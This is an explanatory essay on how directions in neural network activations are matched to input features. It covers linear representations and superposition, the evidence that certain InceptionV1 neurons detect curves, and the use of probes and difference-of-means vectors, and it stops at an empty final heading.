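# Matching directions in a neural network's activations to features of the input, and when single neurons are enough

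## What does it mean for a direction to correspond to a feature?

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes the resulting list, called its activation vector, to the next layer. An activation vector of 500 numbers is also a point in a space with 500 axes, called the layer's activation space. Many researchers think that properties of the input, which they call features, correspond to directions in this space. For example, the presence of a curve at a certain angle in a photograph, or the fact that a sentence is in French, would shift the activation vector in a particular direction. If they are right about a layer, understanding it is largely a matter of finding which direction corresponds to which feature.

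Matching a direction to a feature is sometimes easy. In the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, some feature directions lie along single axes, so one neuron's activation tracks curves within one range of orientations, and a researcher can study that neuron by itself. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

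### Two networks and their neurons

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* explains that InceptionV1 consists of layers, with names such as mixed3a and mixed3b, that each build on the ones before. It is a convolutional network, meaning that it slides small sets of weights across the image. Each set produces one channel, a map with one value per position. The activation vector for a position contains the value of every channel there, with each channel supplying one axis. In an image network, a neuron is a channel. Before a value moves on to the next layer, it passes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

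A transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this list as a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts as a vector that stands for the token, and every later block adds its output to it. Attention blocks add information from other positions. Feed-forward blocks, or MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), work on each position alone. An MLP multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a much longer list, then applies a ReLU or a similar function to each number in that list. The resulting numbers are the MLP activations. The MLP then multiplies them by a second matrix to get back to the original length.

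Elhage and colleagues use "neuron" only for an axis that the architecture makes special, and they call a basis of such axes privileged. MLP activations have neurons in this sense because the ReLU acts on each number separately, which makes the axes matter to the computation. The residual stream has axes but no neurons, since one could rotate its axes, undo the rotation in the weights, and have the same network.

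### The linear formula

A representation is linear, in the definition of Elhage and colleagues, if features correspond to directions. Each feature has a value x, which is how strongly it is present, and a direction W, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation vector. The activation vector is then

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

with one term per feature. Doubling a feature's value doubles its contribution, and two features that occur together contribute the sum of what each would contribute alone.

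"Linear" describes only the step from feature values to activation vector. The features themselves need not be simple functions of the input, and they almost never are. For example, a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses makes a poor curve detector, because a dark curve on a light background and a light curve on a dark background change the sum in opposite directions. Earlier layers do a good deal of nonlinear computation to produce a value for "curve at this angle".

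By contrast, a nonlinear scheme from the same paper packs two numbers x and y, both between 0 and 1, into a single number t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z, where the brackets mean rounding down. With Z = 10, the values 0.37 and 0.5 become 0.35. The first decimal place holds a rounded x and the remainder holds y. No direction stands for y, because an increase in t can come from either number, and a later layer would have to undo the rounding to use either one. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks do much of this, because most of a network's arithmetic is linear and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

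The best-known evidence for linear representations comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, and is older than the transformer. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives something close to "queen", as if gender were a direction. How well this works depends heavily on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, solved 75 percent of the analogies on earlier tests and under 30 percent on a larger one.

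Whether a direction corresponds to a feature also depends on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a transformer trained on records of Othello, a board game with black and white pieces. Linear classifiers trained on its activation vectors could tell black pieces from white ones only 62 to 75 percent of the time, which suggested a nonlinear representation. But linear classifiers could tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99 percent accuracy, so the network does have a direction for whose piece it is. A black piece belongs to the current player on black's turns and to the opponent on white's, so it pushes the activation vector one way along that direction on half the moves and the other way on the rest, and no single direction corresponds to "black".

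The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. By the survey's count, the phrase appeared in 2 new papers in 2022 and in 447 in 2025. The hypothesis has a strong version, that all features have linear directions, and a weak version, that some do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) softens the strong version to "all or the vast majority". There are already counterexamples to the version with "all". For instance, some language models place the days of the week on a circle, which needs two dimensions. Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". They prefer claims about one named feature, at one place in one model, on one dataset, which seems right.

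### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, with values 2 and 1. If the feature directions lie along the axes, W₁ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1), the activation vector is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1). Each neuron's value is one feature's value, so we can read the features from single neurons without considering directions.

Now turn both directions by 30 degrees, to roughly W₁ = (0.87, 0.5) and W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87). The same feature values give

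2 × (0.87, 0.5) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.87) ≈ (1.23, 1.87).

Neither neuron now corresponds to a single feature. The first neuron's value, 1.23, is 0.87 times the first feature minus half the second, and it would be the same if the first feature were 1.42 and the second were absent. Both features can still be recovered by projection. Projecting the activation vector on W₁ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, which gives the first feature: 1.23 × 0.87 + 1.87 × 0.5 ≈ 2. Projecting on W₂ gives the second feature, 1. Anyone who knows the directions can read the features as easily as before, and the next layer's weights can compute the same sums.

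### Writing and detecting

Projection gave the right answer because the two directions were at right angles. If W₁ stays at (1, 0) but W₂ is at 60 degrees to it, at (0.5, 0.87), the values 2 and 1 produce (2.5, 0.87), and projecting on W₁ returns 2.5. The extra 0.5 is interference, a false signal from the second feature in the reading of the first. Projecting on (1, −0.58) instead removes the interference, because that vector is at right angles to W₂. This returns 2 again, but the new vector points 30 degrees away from W₁.

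A feature can have both a writing direction, along which it moves the activation vector, and a detecting direction, onto which we project that vector to measure the feature. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that these are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of equal length. If we double every value on one axis of the residual stream and adjust the weights on either side so that the network computes the same thing as before, the writing direction's entry on that axis doubles, while the detecting direction's entry halves. To convert one direction into the other, we must first choose a way to measure lengths and angles.

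It is easy to confuse the direction that best separates inputs with and without a feature with the direction in which the feature shifts activations, because a common way to look for a feature's direction is to train a linear classifier and take its weights. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) used made-up two-dimensional activation vectors in which a concept shifts points along the horizontal axis while unrelated noise spreads them along a slanted line. The classifier's weight vector tilted away from the noise because that best separates the two groups, so it no longer pointed along the horizontal axis. Subtracting the average of the points without the concept from the average of those with it recovered the axis. In image networks trained on data with artificially controlled concepts, the classifier again separated the groups better, and the difference of averages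 again lay closer to the concept's true direction.

The gap between detecting and writing directions also appears in language models. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active directions out of a large set. It was trained on the 2,048 MLP activations of a one-layer transformer and had 16,384 entries, each with its own detecting and writing direction. Excluding entries that almost never fired, the median cosine between an entry's two directions was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space this large would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the paired directions are related but not nearly identical. The author also reports a bug in how training fixed the length of the writing directions, which may have affected the exact figure.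 In their toy model, Elhage and colleagues avoid the gap by reading each feature back along the direction that wrote it, so it is clear which direction belongs to the feature.

A direction can detect a feature even if the network never uses that direction. In the one-layer transformer, the second matrix of the MLP maps 2,048 numbers to 512, so three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP activations cannot affect anything downstream. A feature represented entirely in those dimensions could be read perfectly from the activations but would not affect the output. Lee and colleagues' definition allows for this. A feature has a linear representation at some place in a model if a weighted sum of the activations there, plus a constant, predicts the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance. Showing that the model uses the representation takes separate evidence that changing it changes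 the output to match.

### What counts as a feature

"Property of the input" is a loose phrase, and attempts to make it precise have not gone well. Elhage and colleagues consider counting any function of the input as a feature, but this is too broad. Cat and car look like features, whereas "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two, and a definition that accepts every function doesn't distinguish features from mixtures. Elhage and colleagues also consider counting only properties that humans understand, but this is too narrow. If AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, picked up on a chemical structure that no chemist had noticed, it would be odd to say that it had not learned a feature.

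"Toy Models of Superposition" tentatively defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper calls this definition slightly circular, understandably, because it uses neurons to define features when the aim is to learn when neurons match features. The definition works well for curves, since researchers find curve neurons across vision models above a certain size. For a property so far seen only mixed with others in shared neurons, the definition predicts that a larger network, which may not exist, would give the property its own neuron.

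Later authors have not agreed on a definition of "feature", and some apply the word to the network rather than the input. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call any subspace a feature and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. It is safer to use "feature" for the property of the input, such as being in French, and "feature direction" for the direction in activation space, because whether the two match is usually what is in dispute.

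### Four properties, and the problem they leave

Elhage and colleagues arrange the ideas so far as four properties, each stricter than the one before.

1. A representation is decomposable if it breaks into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of the other features.
2. It is linear if those features have directions that add up as in the formula.
3. It is free of superposition if the matrix WᵀW is invertible, where W has the feature directions as its columns.
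4. It is basis-aligned if every feature direction has a single nonzero entry, and so lies along one neuron's axis. If each direction has only a few nonzero entries, it is partially basis-aligned.

The matrix in the third property lists how much each pair of directions overlaps, and it is invertible when no direction is a combination of the others. Two directions at 60 degrees interfere but still pass this test, and better-chosen detecting directions recover both values. Three directions in a plane always fail it. If they are 120 degrees apart and all three features have the value 1, the contributions cancel to (0, 0), which is also the layer's output when no feature is present. A network can still benefit from such an arrangement if its features are seldom present together.

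The pair of directions rotated by 30 degrees has the first three properties but not the fourth. A layer in which every feature has its own neuron has all four. Elhage and colleagues expect the first two properties to be widespread and the other two to hold only sometimes. In the ordinary case, then, we can hope that the directions exist, but we don't know where they are. They describe the remaining task as determining which directions correspond to which independent features.

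The formula alone cannot determine the feature values or their directions. Someone who records activation vectors sees only (1.23, 1.87), not the feature values and directions behind it. The values 2 and 1 along the turned directions account for this vector exactly, but so do the values 1.23 and 1.87 along the axes. Yao and colleagues give the general rule that multiplying the matrix of directions by any invertible matrix B, and the feature values by its inverse, leaves every activation vector unchanged. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, all these answers belong to one equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that we cannot distinguish with the available evidence.

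Choosing among the possible directions requires something more, such as labelled examples, an architecture that favours the axes, or an assumption about the features. For example, if most inputs contain only one of the two features, the recorded points cluster along two lines, at 30 and 120 degrees, and these lines show the features' directions.

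## How was it shown that some InceptionV1 neurons detect curves?

InceptionV1 was trained to sort photographs into categories, many of them dog breeds, not to detect curves. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI nevertheless found ten neurons in the layer mixed3b (3b for short) that each seemed to respond to curves at one orientation. They expected to understand these neurons within a week, but the work took months, and they published the results in 2020. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls the curve neurons likely the best characterised in the network.

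Researchers' disagreement over whether networks contain meaningful neurons was the reason for studying these ten at such length. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that some researchers took the existence of such neurons as almost trivial, while others suspected that the reported examples were mistakes and that image networks respond mostly to texture. Curve detectors fall between the edge detectors in the first layer, called Gabor filters, which almost everyone accepts, and neurons for ears or faces, which many people doubt. Curves are also easy to draw, so an experimenter can make as many test images as necessary, and layer 3b is close enough to the input that one can trace every connection back to the pixels.

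### Four claims

A neuron fires when its value after the ReLU is above zero. It is fairly easy to show that when one of these ten neurons fires strongly, the image contains a curve. Saying that the neuron detects curves means claiming more than this, and Cammarata's team distinguished four claims.

1. Causality: the curve itself makes the neuron fire, and not something that often accompanies curves.
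2. Generality: the neuron responds to curves of many radii, colours, brightnesses and textures.
3. Purity: the neuron has no meaningful second function. In the terms used for superposition, it is monosemantic.
4. Family: the neurons together cover all orientations.

A neuron that detects clock faces would fire reliably on images containing curves but would not satisfy the first claim. A neuron that fired for both curves and fur could satisfy the first two claims but not the third.

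### Optimised images and photographs

The team began with feature visualisation, a method that starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a chosen neuron's value. For the curve neurons, this always produced images of curves, even when the team added a term that rewarded differences between the images. Olah and colleagues count this as evidence of causality, since everything in the final image is there because it raised the neuron's value. It is also evidence of purity, because if a neuron responded about equally to curves and to fur, a procedure that rewards variety should have produced some fur.

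But an optimised image shows only what excites a neuron most. The neuron could behave differently at ordinary activation levels, or respond weakly to a second kind of image that the optimisation never produces. So the team also tested responses to ImageNet, the photographs used to train InceptionV1. They concentrated on one neuron, number 379 in the layer (written 3b:379), because some of the experiments took a lot of manual labour.

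Before the ReLU, the value of 3b:379 averages about −200, so the neuron is usually well short of firing. It fires in about 11 percent of cases, and among those, higher activations are exponentially rarer.

The team randomly sampled photographs from every level of the neuron's value before the ReLU, including negative levels. The highest levels contained curves like those in the optimised images. Weakly positive values came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Near zero, the team found mostly straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away. The neuron's value falls gradually as the image departs from its preferred curve, and no other subject takes over at any level. This is more direct evidence than the optimised images that the neuron responds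 only to its preferred kind of curve, because the sampling could have revealed a weak second function.

Photographs alone, however, don't show what in them excites a neuron. Many of the photographs that most excite 3b:379 are of clocks, and a neuron that detected clocks would have had much the same top images. The team used attribution to find which part of a photograph was responsible. Before its ReLU, a neuron in 3b is a weighted sum of values in the previous layer, mixed3a, plus a constant, so each earlier neuron contributes its own value multiplied by the connecting weight. The team then used feature visualisation again to generate an image that excites the earlier neurons in proportion to their contributions. The generated images showed curves, so the neuron was responding to the curves in the clock photographs.

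The sum of contributions is an approximation. The path from mixed3a to the curve neurons passes through a narrow intermediate step with its own ReLU, which Olah and colleagues ignore when they multiply the two sets of weights together. The approximation is probably good enough to tell a curve from the rest of a clock.

### Labels given without sight of the activations

In another experiment, the team drew a fixed number of photographs from each 100-unit range of 3b:379's activation. Cammarata then sorted the photographs, more than 800 in total, by hand without seeing their activations. He used four groups: curves at about the right orientation, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees from the right orientation. When the team compared his labels with the activations, the groups separated cleanly.

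Some images had excited the neuron even though Cammarata had put them in neither of the first two groups. In many of these, attribution highlighted faint curves. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge because looking at hundreds of curved images produces afterimages, which can be mistaken for faint curves. The team concluded that 3b:379 was responding to real curves that Cammarata had missed, making it a superhuman curve detector in these cases. This may well be right, but the correction lacked the safeguard of the original labelling, and someone who has just seen a generated drawing of a curve laid over a photograph is more likely to find a curve there.

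The clean separation also depends on the sampling. Most images don't excite the neuron at all, and most of the others excite it weakly, so taking equal numbers from each band gives strong activations far more weight than they have in practice. After the team corrected for how common each level is, most of the images labelled as curves fell among the weak or absent activations. Curves make up a small share of the images at those levels, but those levels contain far more images than the rest. The team did not report recall, the share of all curves that make the neuron fire, because a few labelling errors among the images that leave the neuron silent would have greatly distorted it.

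The team instead measured how much each activation level contributed to the neuron's expected activation, by multiplying the level by its probability. For example, if a neuron has the value 10 at 100 positions and the value 500 at two, each group adds 1,000 to the total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the expected activation of 3b:379.

Fifty-five percent is not a high share for a neuron with no other function. The team attributed the remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The photographs sampled at low activation levels fit this explanation, because they showed no second recurring subject, as they would have for a polysemantic neuron. But 45 percent is a lot of output to attribute to error and noise, and a second labeller would have helped to settle how much of it was labelling error. Curves may also account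 for more than 55 percent of the output that the network uses, because some later steps in InceptionV1 keep only the highest value in each neighbourhood. This favours the rare strong activations, which came almost entirely from curves.

### Rotated photographs and drawn shapes

To test whether the curve neurons form a family, with each one detecting curves at a different orientation, researchers took photographs that strongly activated one of them, rotated the photographs, and recorded how all ten neurons responded. Each neuron's response rose and fell in a bell shape around its own preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next one started. If the neurons were responding to different objects that happen to contain curves, we wouldn't expect them to fire in order as a photograph rotated.

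Photographs come without labels for radius or orientation, so the team also drew its own curves, a common method in the neuroscience of vision. It varied the radius and orientation and plotted each neuron's response to every combination. The most effective drawings raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and they resembled the neuron's optimised image in orientation and curvature. Since these drawings contain no clocks, wheels or fur, the responses are also good evidence that the curve itself causes the neuron to activate.

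Each neuron responded to a wide range of radii. It responded to the widest range of orientations when the drawings were tightly curved, and the range narrowed as they got closer to straight lines, which made the plots triangular. The team's explanation is that a tight curve contains pieces at many orientations, and a full circle contains all of them, so a circle can partly activate any curve neuron. Changing the colours of the drawings and filling in the shapes made little difference. These tests are the main evidence that the neurons detect curves in general.

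The neurons also responded to drawings of straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, but only weakly and within a narrow band of orientations. This meant they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. As a control, the team drew angles, each made of two straight lines that meet at a corner. An angle excited a neuron when one of its lines ran in the same direction as part of the preferred curve, and most strongly when both did, which is when an angle looks most like the curve. The team then drew a series of shapes that went from angles to smooth arcs in small steps, and the strongest response rose with every step towards roundness. Olah and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the neurons do not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.

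The neurons also respond weakly to edges and angles, so a critic could say they are not pure curve detectors. Cammarata's team treats these weak responses as a by-product of how the network detects curves, which is by adding up evidence from short pieces. The graded series supports this explanation. An angle shares some pieces with a curve and gets a partial response, and the response grows as the shape shares more of them.

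### Unstable responses, gaps and a neuron for cups

The same plots showed a weakness in the generality claim, which is that the neurons respond to many kinds of curves but may not respond to a particular one. Thin streaks ran through the triangles, where a barely visible change in a drawing's radius or orientation changed the response by several standard deviations. The team called the neurons fragile and found the same problem in edge detectors as early as the network's second layer. They expected that worse cases exist, because these drawings varied in only two ways, while a photograph can vary in every pixel.

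The optimised images also showed an oddity the team named combing, in which short lines at right angles to a curve make a curve neuron fire slightly more. The team suggested that this may be because many curves in photographs have such lines, such as spoked wheels and clocks with marks around the rim, or that it may be a side effect of a convenient way to arrange the weights. They did not favour either explanation. Combing also occurs in networks trained on other photographs, so it is probably not an accident of InceptionV1.

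The curve detectors also do not cover every orientation. The team plotted the family's responses as a radial tuning curve, a circular plot in which the distance from the centre shows how strongly a neuron responds to a curve at that angle. The plot for the neurons in 3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. This is partly because other neurons in the layer, called double curve detectors, respond to curves at two very different orientations and help to fill the gaps.

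Double-curve neurons don't count among the ten because the definition requires a single preferred orientation. Some orientations in the gaps between the ten have no neuron to themselves, so neurons match features only partially, even in this showcase example. Gorton suspected that double-curve neurons are a case of superposition, and used a sparse autoencoder to split one of them mainly into two single-curve directions and a weaker double-curve one. Other directions from the same method filled several of the gaps.

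Curve neurons in the layers on either side of 3b are less tidy. Two layers earlier, in conv2d2, some neurons respond to sets of small concentric curves and others to lines with short perpendicular lines attached. Both kinds respond to one range of orientations and also, weakly, to the range 180 degrees away, which the team called an echo. The curve neurons in 3a still have echoes, but those in 3b do not.

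In the layer after 3b, neuron 4a:406 looks on a radial plot like a neuron for upward-facing curves with unexplained responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the team preferred to describe it as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. Someone who had tested it only with drawn curves would have called it a messy curve neuron, because such drawings can't reveal that a neuron mainly responds to something else. Photographs were necessary for 3b:379 for the same reason.

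### How the weights build a curve

Besides studying what the neurons respond to, the same group examined how the network's weights produce those responses. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as an algorithm recovered from the weights.

The algorithm starts with the Gabor filters of the first layer. Each filter computes a weighted sum of pixel values that is high for an edge at one orientation with a particular side dark. Swapping light and dark reverses the sign of the sum. Most of the filters come in pairs, with one the negative of the other. Neurons in the second layer have positive weights from both members of a pair, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark. They are also less sensitive to the edge's exact position than the first-layer filters.

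The third layer, conv2d2, combines short edges that lie end to end into lines and very small curves. Neurons in mixed3a combine those into larger curves, and Olah and colleagues call these neurons early curve detectors. The ten neurons in mixed3b combine the outputs of these early curve detectors with those of neurons for lines.

Olah and colleagues explain this last step using the weights between neurons in mixed3a and 3b. The connection from one neuron to another is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. If both neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron's value is therefore high when the earlier one fires at successive points along an arc, as it would if short curved pieces joined into a longer curve. Early neurons with the opposite orientation have negative weights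 along the arc, so a curve that bends the other way lowers the value. This explains why the photographs that gave 3b:379 its lowest values contained curves at the wrong orientation rather than blank backgrounds.

If the earlier neuron's orientation is close but not equal to the later one's, the weights are often larger on the side of the arc that the earlier neuron fits better. The next curve neuron in the family has the same arrangement of weights, but rotated. Olah and colleagues call a circuit with this symmetry equivariant. Because of the symmetry, explaining one curve neuron largely explains the other nine.

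These weights support two of the four claims. One is causality, since we can follow the arithmetic by which a curve raises the neuron's value. The other is purity, since Olah and colleagues saw no second group of strong weights that would make the neuron fire for something else. They did find many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. These could give the neuron a weak second function, though each has little influence by itself.

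The curve neurons' connections to the next layer are also consistent with curve detection. Neurons that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature receive input from the curve neurons, with weights arranged as expected for building those shapes from curves. Later parts of the network therefore use the neurons as curve detectors.

### Hand-written neurons in place of the learned ones

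If this account of the weights is right, a person should be able to use it to write a working curve detector. Chris Olah did this with a small program that set the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons across five layers, from edge filters up to curves, without copying the learned values. Cammarata then extended the work for publication. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial and learned neurons responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations.

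The group also put the artificial neurons into the network. Neel Nanda writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the field, that the circuit has roughly 50,000 parameters and that inserting the hand-coded neurons "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. This is a demanding test of an explanation, because a vague or partly wrong account of the weights could sound plausible but would be unlikely to produce a replacement that later layers can use.

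The account is incomplete, as the word "mostly" allows. One known gap is that the artificial neurons lack the learned neurons' tolerance of colour and texture. The comparison on drawn curves could not reveal this because plain drawings contain little colour or texture. Nanda lists as open problems whether someone could write a version that includes colour, and how much of the original performance it would recover.

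Nanda also suggests applying causal scrubbing, a test from the research group Redwood. It replaces the activations that are irrelevant according to an explanation with activations from other inputs and checks whether the network behaves as before. For curve neurons, this would test whether the many small weights matter. The hand-written circuit shows that the proposed algorithm can produce responses close to the learned ones, but not that the learned weights do nothing else. Nanda expects the test to be difficult to adapt, because precisely controlled images are much harder to create than precisely controlled text.

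### Repeat tests

Gorton repeated the drawn-curve experiment on InceptionV1 in 2024 and plotted the neurons' responses next to those of directions from a sparse autoencoder. Some of the directions closely matched the known curve neurons, although the autoencoder had no information about the earlier labels. Gorton also found that a conversion of InceptionV1 to the PyTorch library had slightly changed one of the network's normalisation steps, which significantly altered its behaviour. Gorton corrected this step so that both studies used the same model.

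A second experiment tested the family claim without starting from hand-picked neurons. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) showed a network 32 versions of each photograph, consisting of 16 rotations and their mirror images. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the activation vector for the original photograph and learns to predict the activation vectors for all 32 versions. Each learned feature therefore has 32 directions in mixed3b, one per version, and comparing them shows which rotations leave the feature's effect unchanged.

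The directions for a curve matched again only after a rotation of 360 degrees. Those for a straight line matched after 180 degrees, as expected, because a line looks the same upside down. When Gorton grouped the learned features by whether one could turn into another by rotation or reflection, the groups largely agreed with the families that earlier researchers had put together by eye. This shows that the curve family is not a product of the researchers' choice of neurons, though it does not show that each curve has its own neuron, because the method works with directions.

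### Curve neurons in other networks

Olah and colleagues found curve neurons in every image network of non-trivial size that they examined carefully. Their examples come from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, three convolutional networks with different architectures. They also found a few of the same low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of pictures of places, but they do not list which features. They call all this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet compared the networks systematically. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah again reported curve detectors in every vision model the group had looked at.

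The systematic comparison seems never to have appeared. Distill, the online journal that published the group's work, announced three articles about the curve neurons. Cammarata's team intended one of them to compare models, but the journal's index lists no such article. The examples are still hard to dismiss as coincidence because the networks differ in depth and design. However, only ten neurons, all in one network, have had the full set of tests, so the evidence for the others is weaker.

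Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to the residual stream, which has no neurons, and found curve detectors among the learned directions in the second layer. The researchers repeated the radial tuning curves for these directions and found that each responded to one range of angles and that together they covered the full circle. So image networks of quite different designs seem to learn to represent curves, but they don't need a neuron for each range of orientations to do so.

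### Ten curve features or one

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) questions whether individual neurons are the right unit. Orientation is continuous, so any division into ten ranges is somewhat arbitrary. Fel and colleagues, who include Cammarata, used a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns small groups of directions instead of single ones. One group was active for curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, the group's contribution to the activation vector moved along a closed loop. The researchers conclude that each curve neuron responds to part of this single structure.

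They allowed the group 16 dimensions and split the loop into harmonics, components that repeat a whole number of times per turn, to see how it was spread across those dimensions. The first harmonic, which repeats every 360 degrees, accounted for 59 percent of the variance. The second, which repeats every 180 degrees, accounted for 18 percent, and the third, which repeats every 120 degrees, for 12 percent.

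Fel and colleagues propose that curve neurons that respond at two opposite orientations read from the second harmonic, which could explain the second response. In an invented example, a neuron's value before the ReLU is cos θ + 1.2 cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between the drawn curve and the neuron's preferred orientation. The value is 2.2 at the preferred orientation, negative at 90 degrees, and 0.2 at 180 degrees, so the neuron responds strongly at its preferred orientation and weakly at the opposite one. If the weight on cos 2θ were below 1, the value at 180 degrees would be negative and the ReLU would remove the weaker response. This could be why the neurons in 3b don't respond at the opposite orientation.

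The ten neurons are still distinct parts of the network, because the ReLU acts on each one separately and the next layer's weights multiply their individual values. Whether one neuron is enough depends on how the feature is described. A single neuron can detect "a curve within this range of orientations", but representing "the orientation of a curve" takes at least two dimensions, and each neuron responds to only part of the range of orientations.

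## How is a direction matched to a feature, and how is the match tested?

The curve neurons were a favourable case, because each candidate direction was a single axis and the researchers could draw the feature. Usually a researcher knows only the feature or only the direction and has to find the other. The methods for doing this work for any direction, including a single neuron's axis.

### From a feature to a direction

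To find the direction for a known feature, researchers collect inputs with the feature and inputs without it, run the network on both sets, and record the activation vectors at one place in the network. The simplest candidate is the difference of means,

d = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation vector for the inputs with the feature and μ₋ is the average for the others. The main alternative is a probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the same vectors. The usual kind, logistic regression, computes the probability that an input has the feature as

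p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·a + b)))

where a is the activation vector, w·a is its projection on a list of weights w, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for inputs with the feature and close to 0 for the rest. The candidate direction is then w.

As the experiment with slanted noise showed, the two methods can give different answers. Suppose that in an invented layer with two neurons, being in French shifts the activation vector by (2, 0). Formal text shifts it by (2, 2) and informal text by (−2, −2), whatever the language. There are four kinds of text:

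| Text | Activation vector | Projection on (1, 0) | Projection on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, formal | (4, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| French, informal | (0, −2) | 0 | 2 |
| Not French, formal | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Not French, informal | (−2, −2) | −2 | 0 |

The French texts average (2, 0) and the others average (0, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), exactly the shift that French causes. But it is a poor detector, because a threshold halfway between the two averages misclassifies the informal French text and the formal non-French text. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which separates the groups perfectly because formality doesn't change the projection onto it. However, (1, −1) is not the shift that French causes. It equals (2, 0) minus half of (2, 2), so adding it to an activation vector makes the text more French and less formal.

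*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) shows how the two directions are related. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors within each group, then Σ⁻¹d is d corrected for other variation in the data. With unlimited data and two groups that spread out in the same way, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹d. So d can serve as the feature direction and Σ⁻¹d as the detector. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does this with 5,000 examples of each kind per concept. It uses the plain difference to trace causes inside the network and a corrected version only to measure accuracy.

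How much the choice matters depends on the feature and the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two directions in a Llama model and a Qwen model. They were nearly the same for compassion, with an average cosine of 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, the average cosine was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees. Honest and dishonest examples were also harder to separate in Qwen.

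Neither method can correct for badly chosen inputs. If every French text in the example were formal and every other text informal, the difference of means would be (4, 2) − (−2, −2) = (6, 4), which reflects formality more than French. Marks and Tegmark had this problem when they looked for a truth direction in the LLaMA-2 language models. In their statements about which country a city is in, true statements were also more probable as text, with a correlation of 0.85. In the negated versions, such as "Paris is not in France", the correlation was −0.63 for the largest model. When a probe is trained on both sets together, truth still separates the true statements from the false ones, but probability is much less useful for doing so. Probes trained this way did better on other negated statements.

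Researchers were taking directions from classifiers before they applied the method to chatbots. Barez and colleagues date the peak of probing to between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be extracted from a layer. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim and colleagues applied the idea to concepts chosen by the user. To find a direction for stripes, an analyst collects photographs of striped objects and random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets' activation vectors. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV.

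Kim's method then estimates whether the network uses the concept for a given class, such as zebras. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formula. For each zebra photograph, one computes the slope of the zebra output along the CAV v,

S = ∇h(a)·v

where h is the function from the layer's activation vector to the zebra output. The final score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If a tiny step towards stripes would raise the output for 80 photographs out of 100, the score is 0.8. This goes further than a probe's accuracy because it involves the rest of the network. However, it counts only the sign of each slope, so a direction with a negligible effect on every photograph would score 1.

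### Why a probe can succeed on information the network never uses

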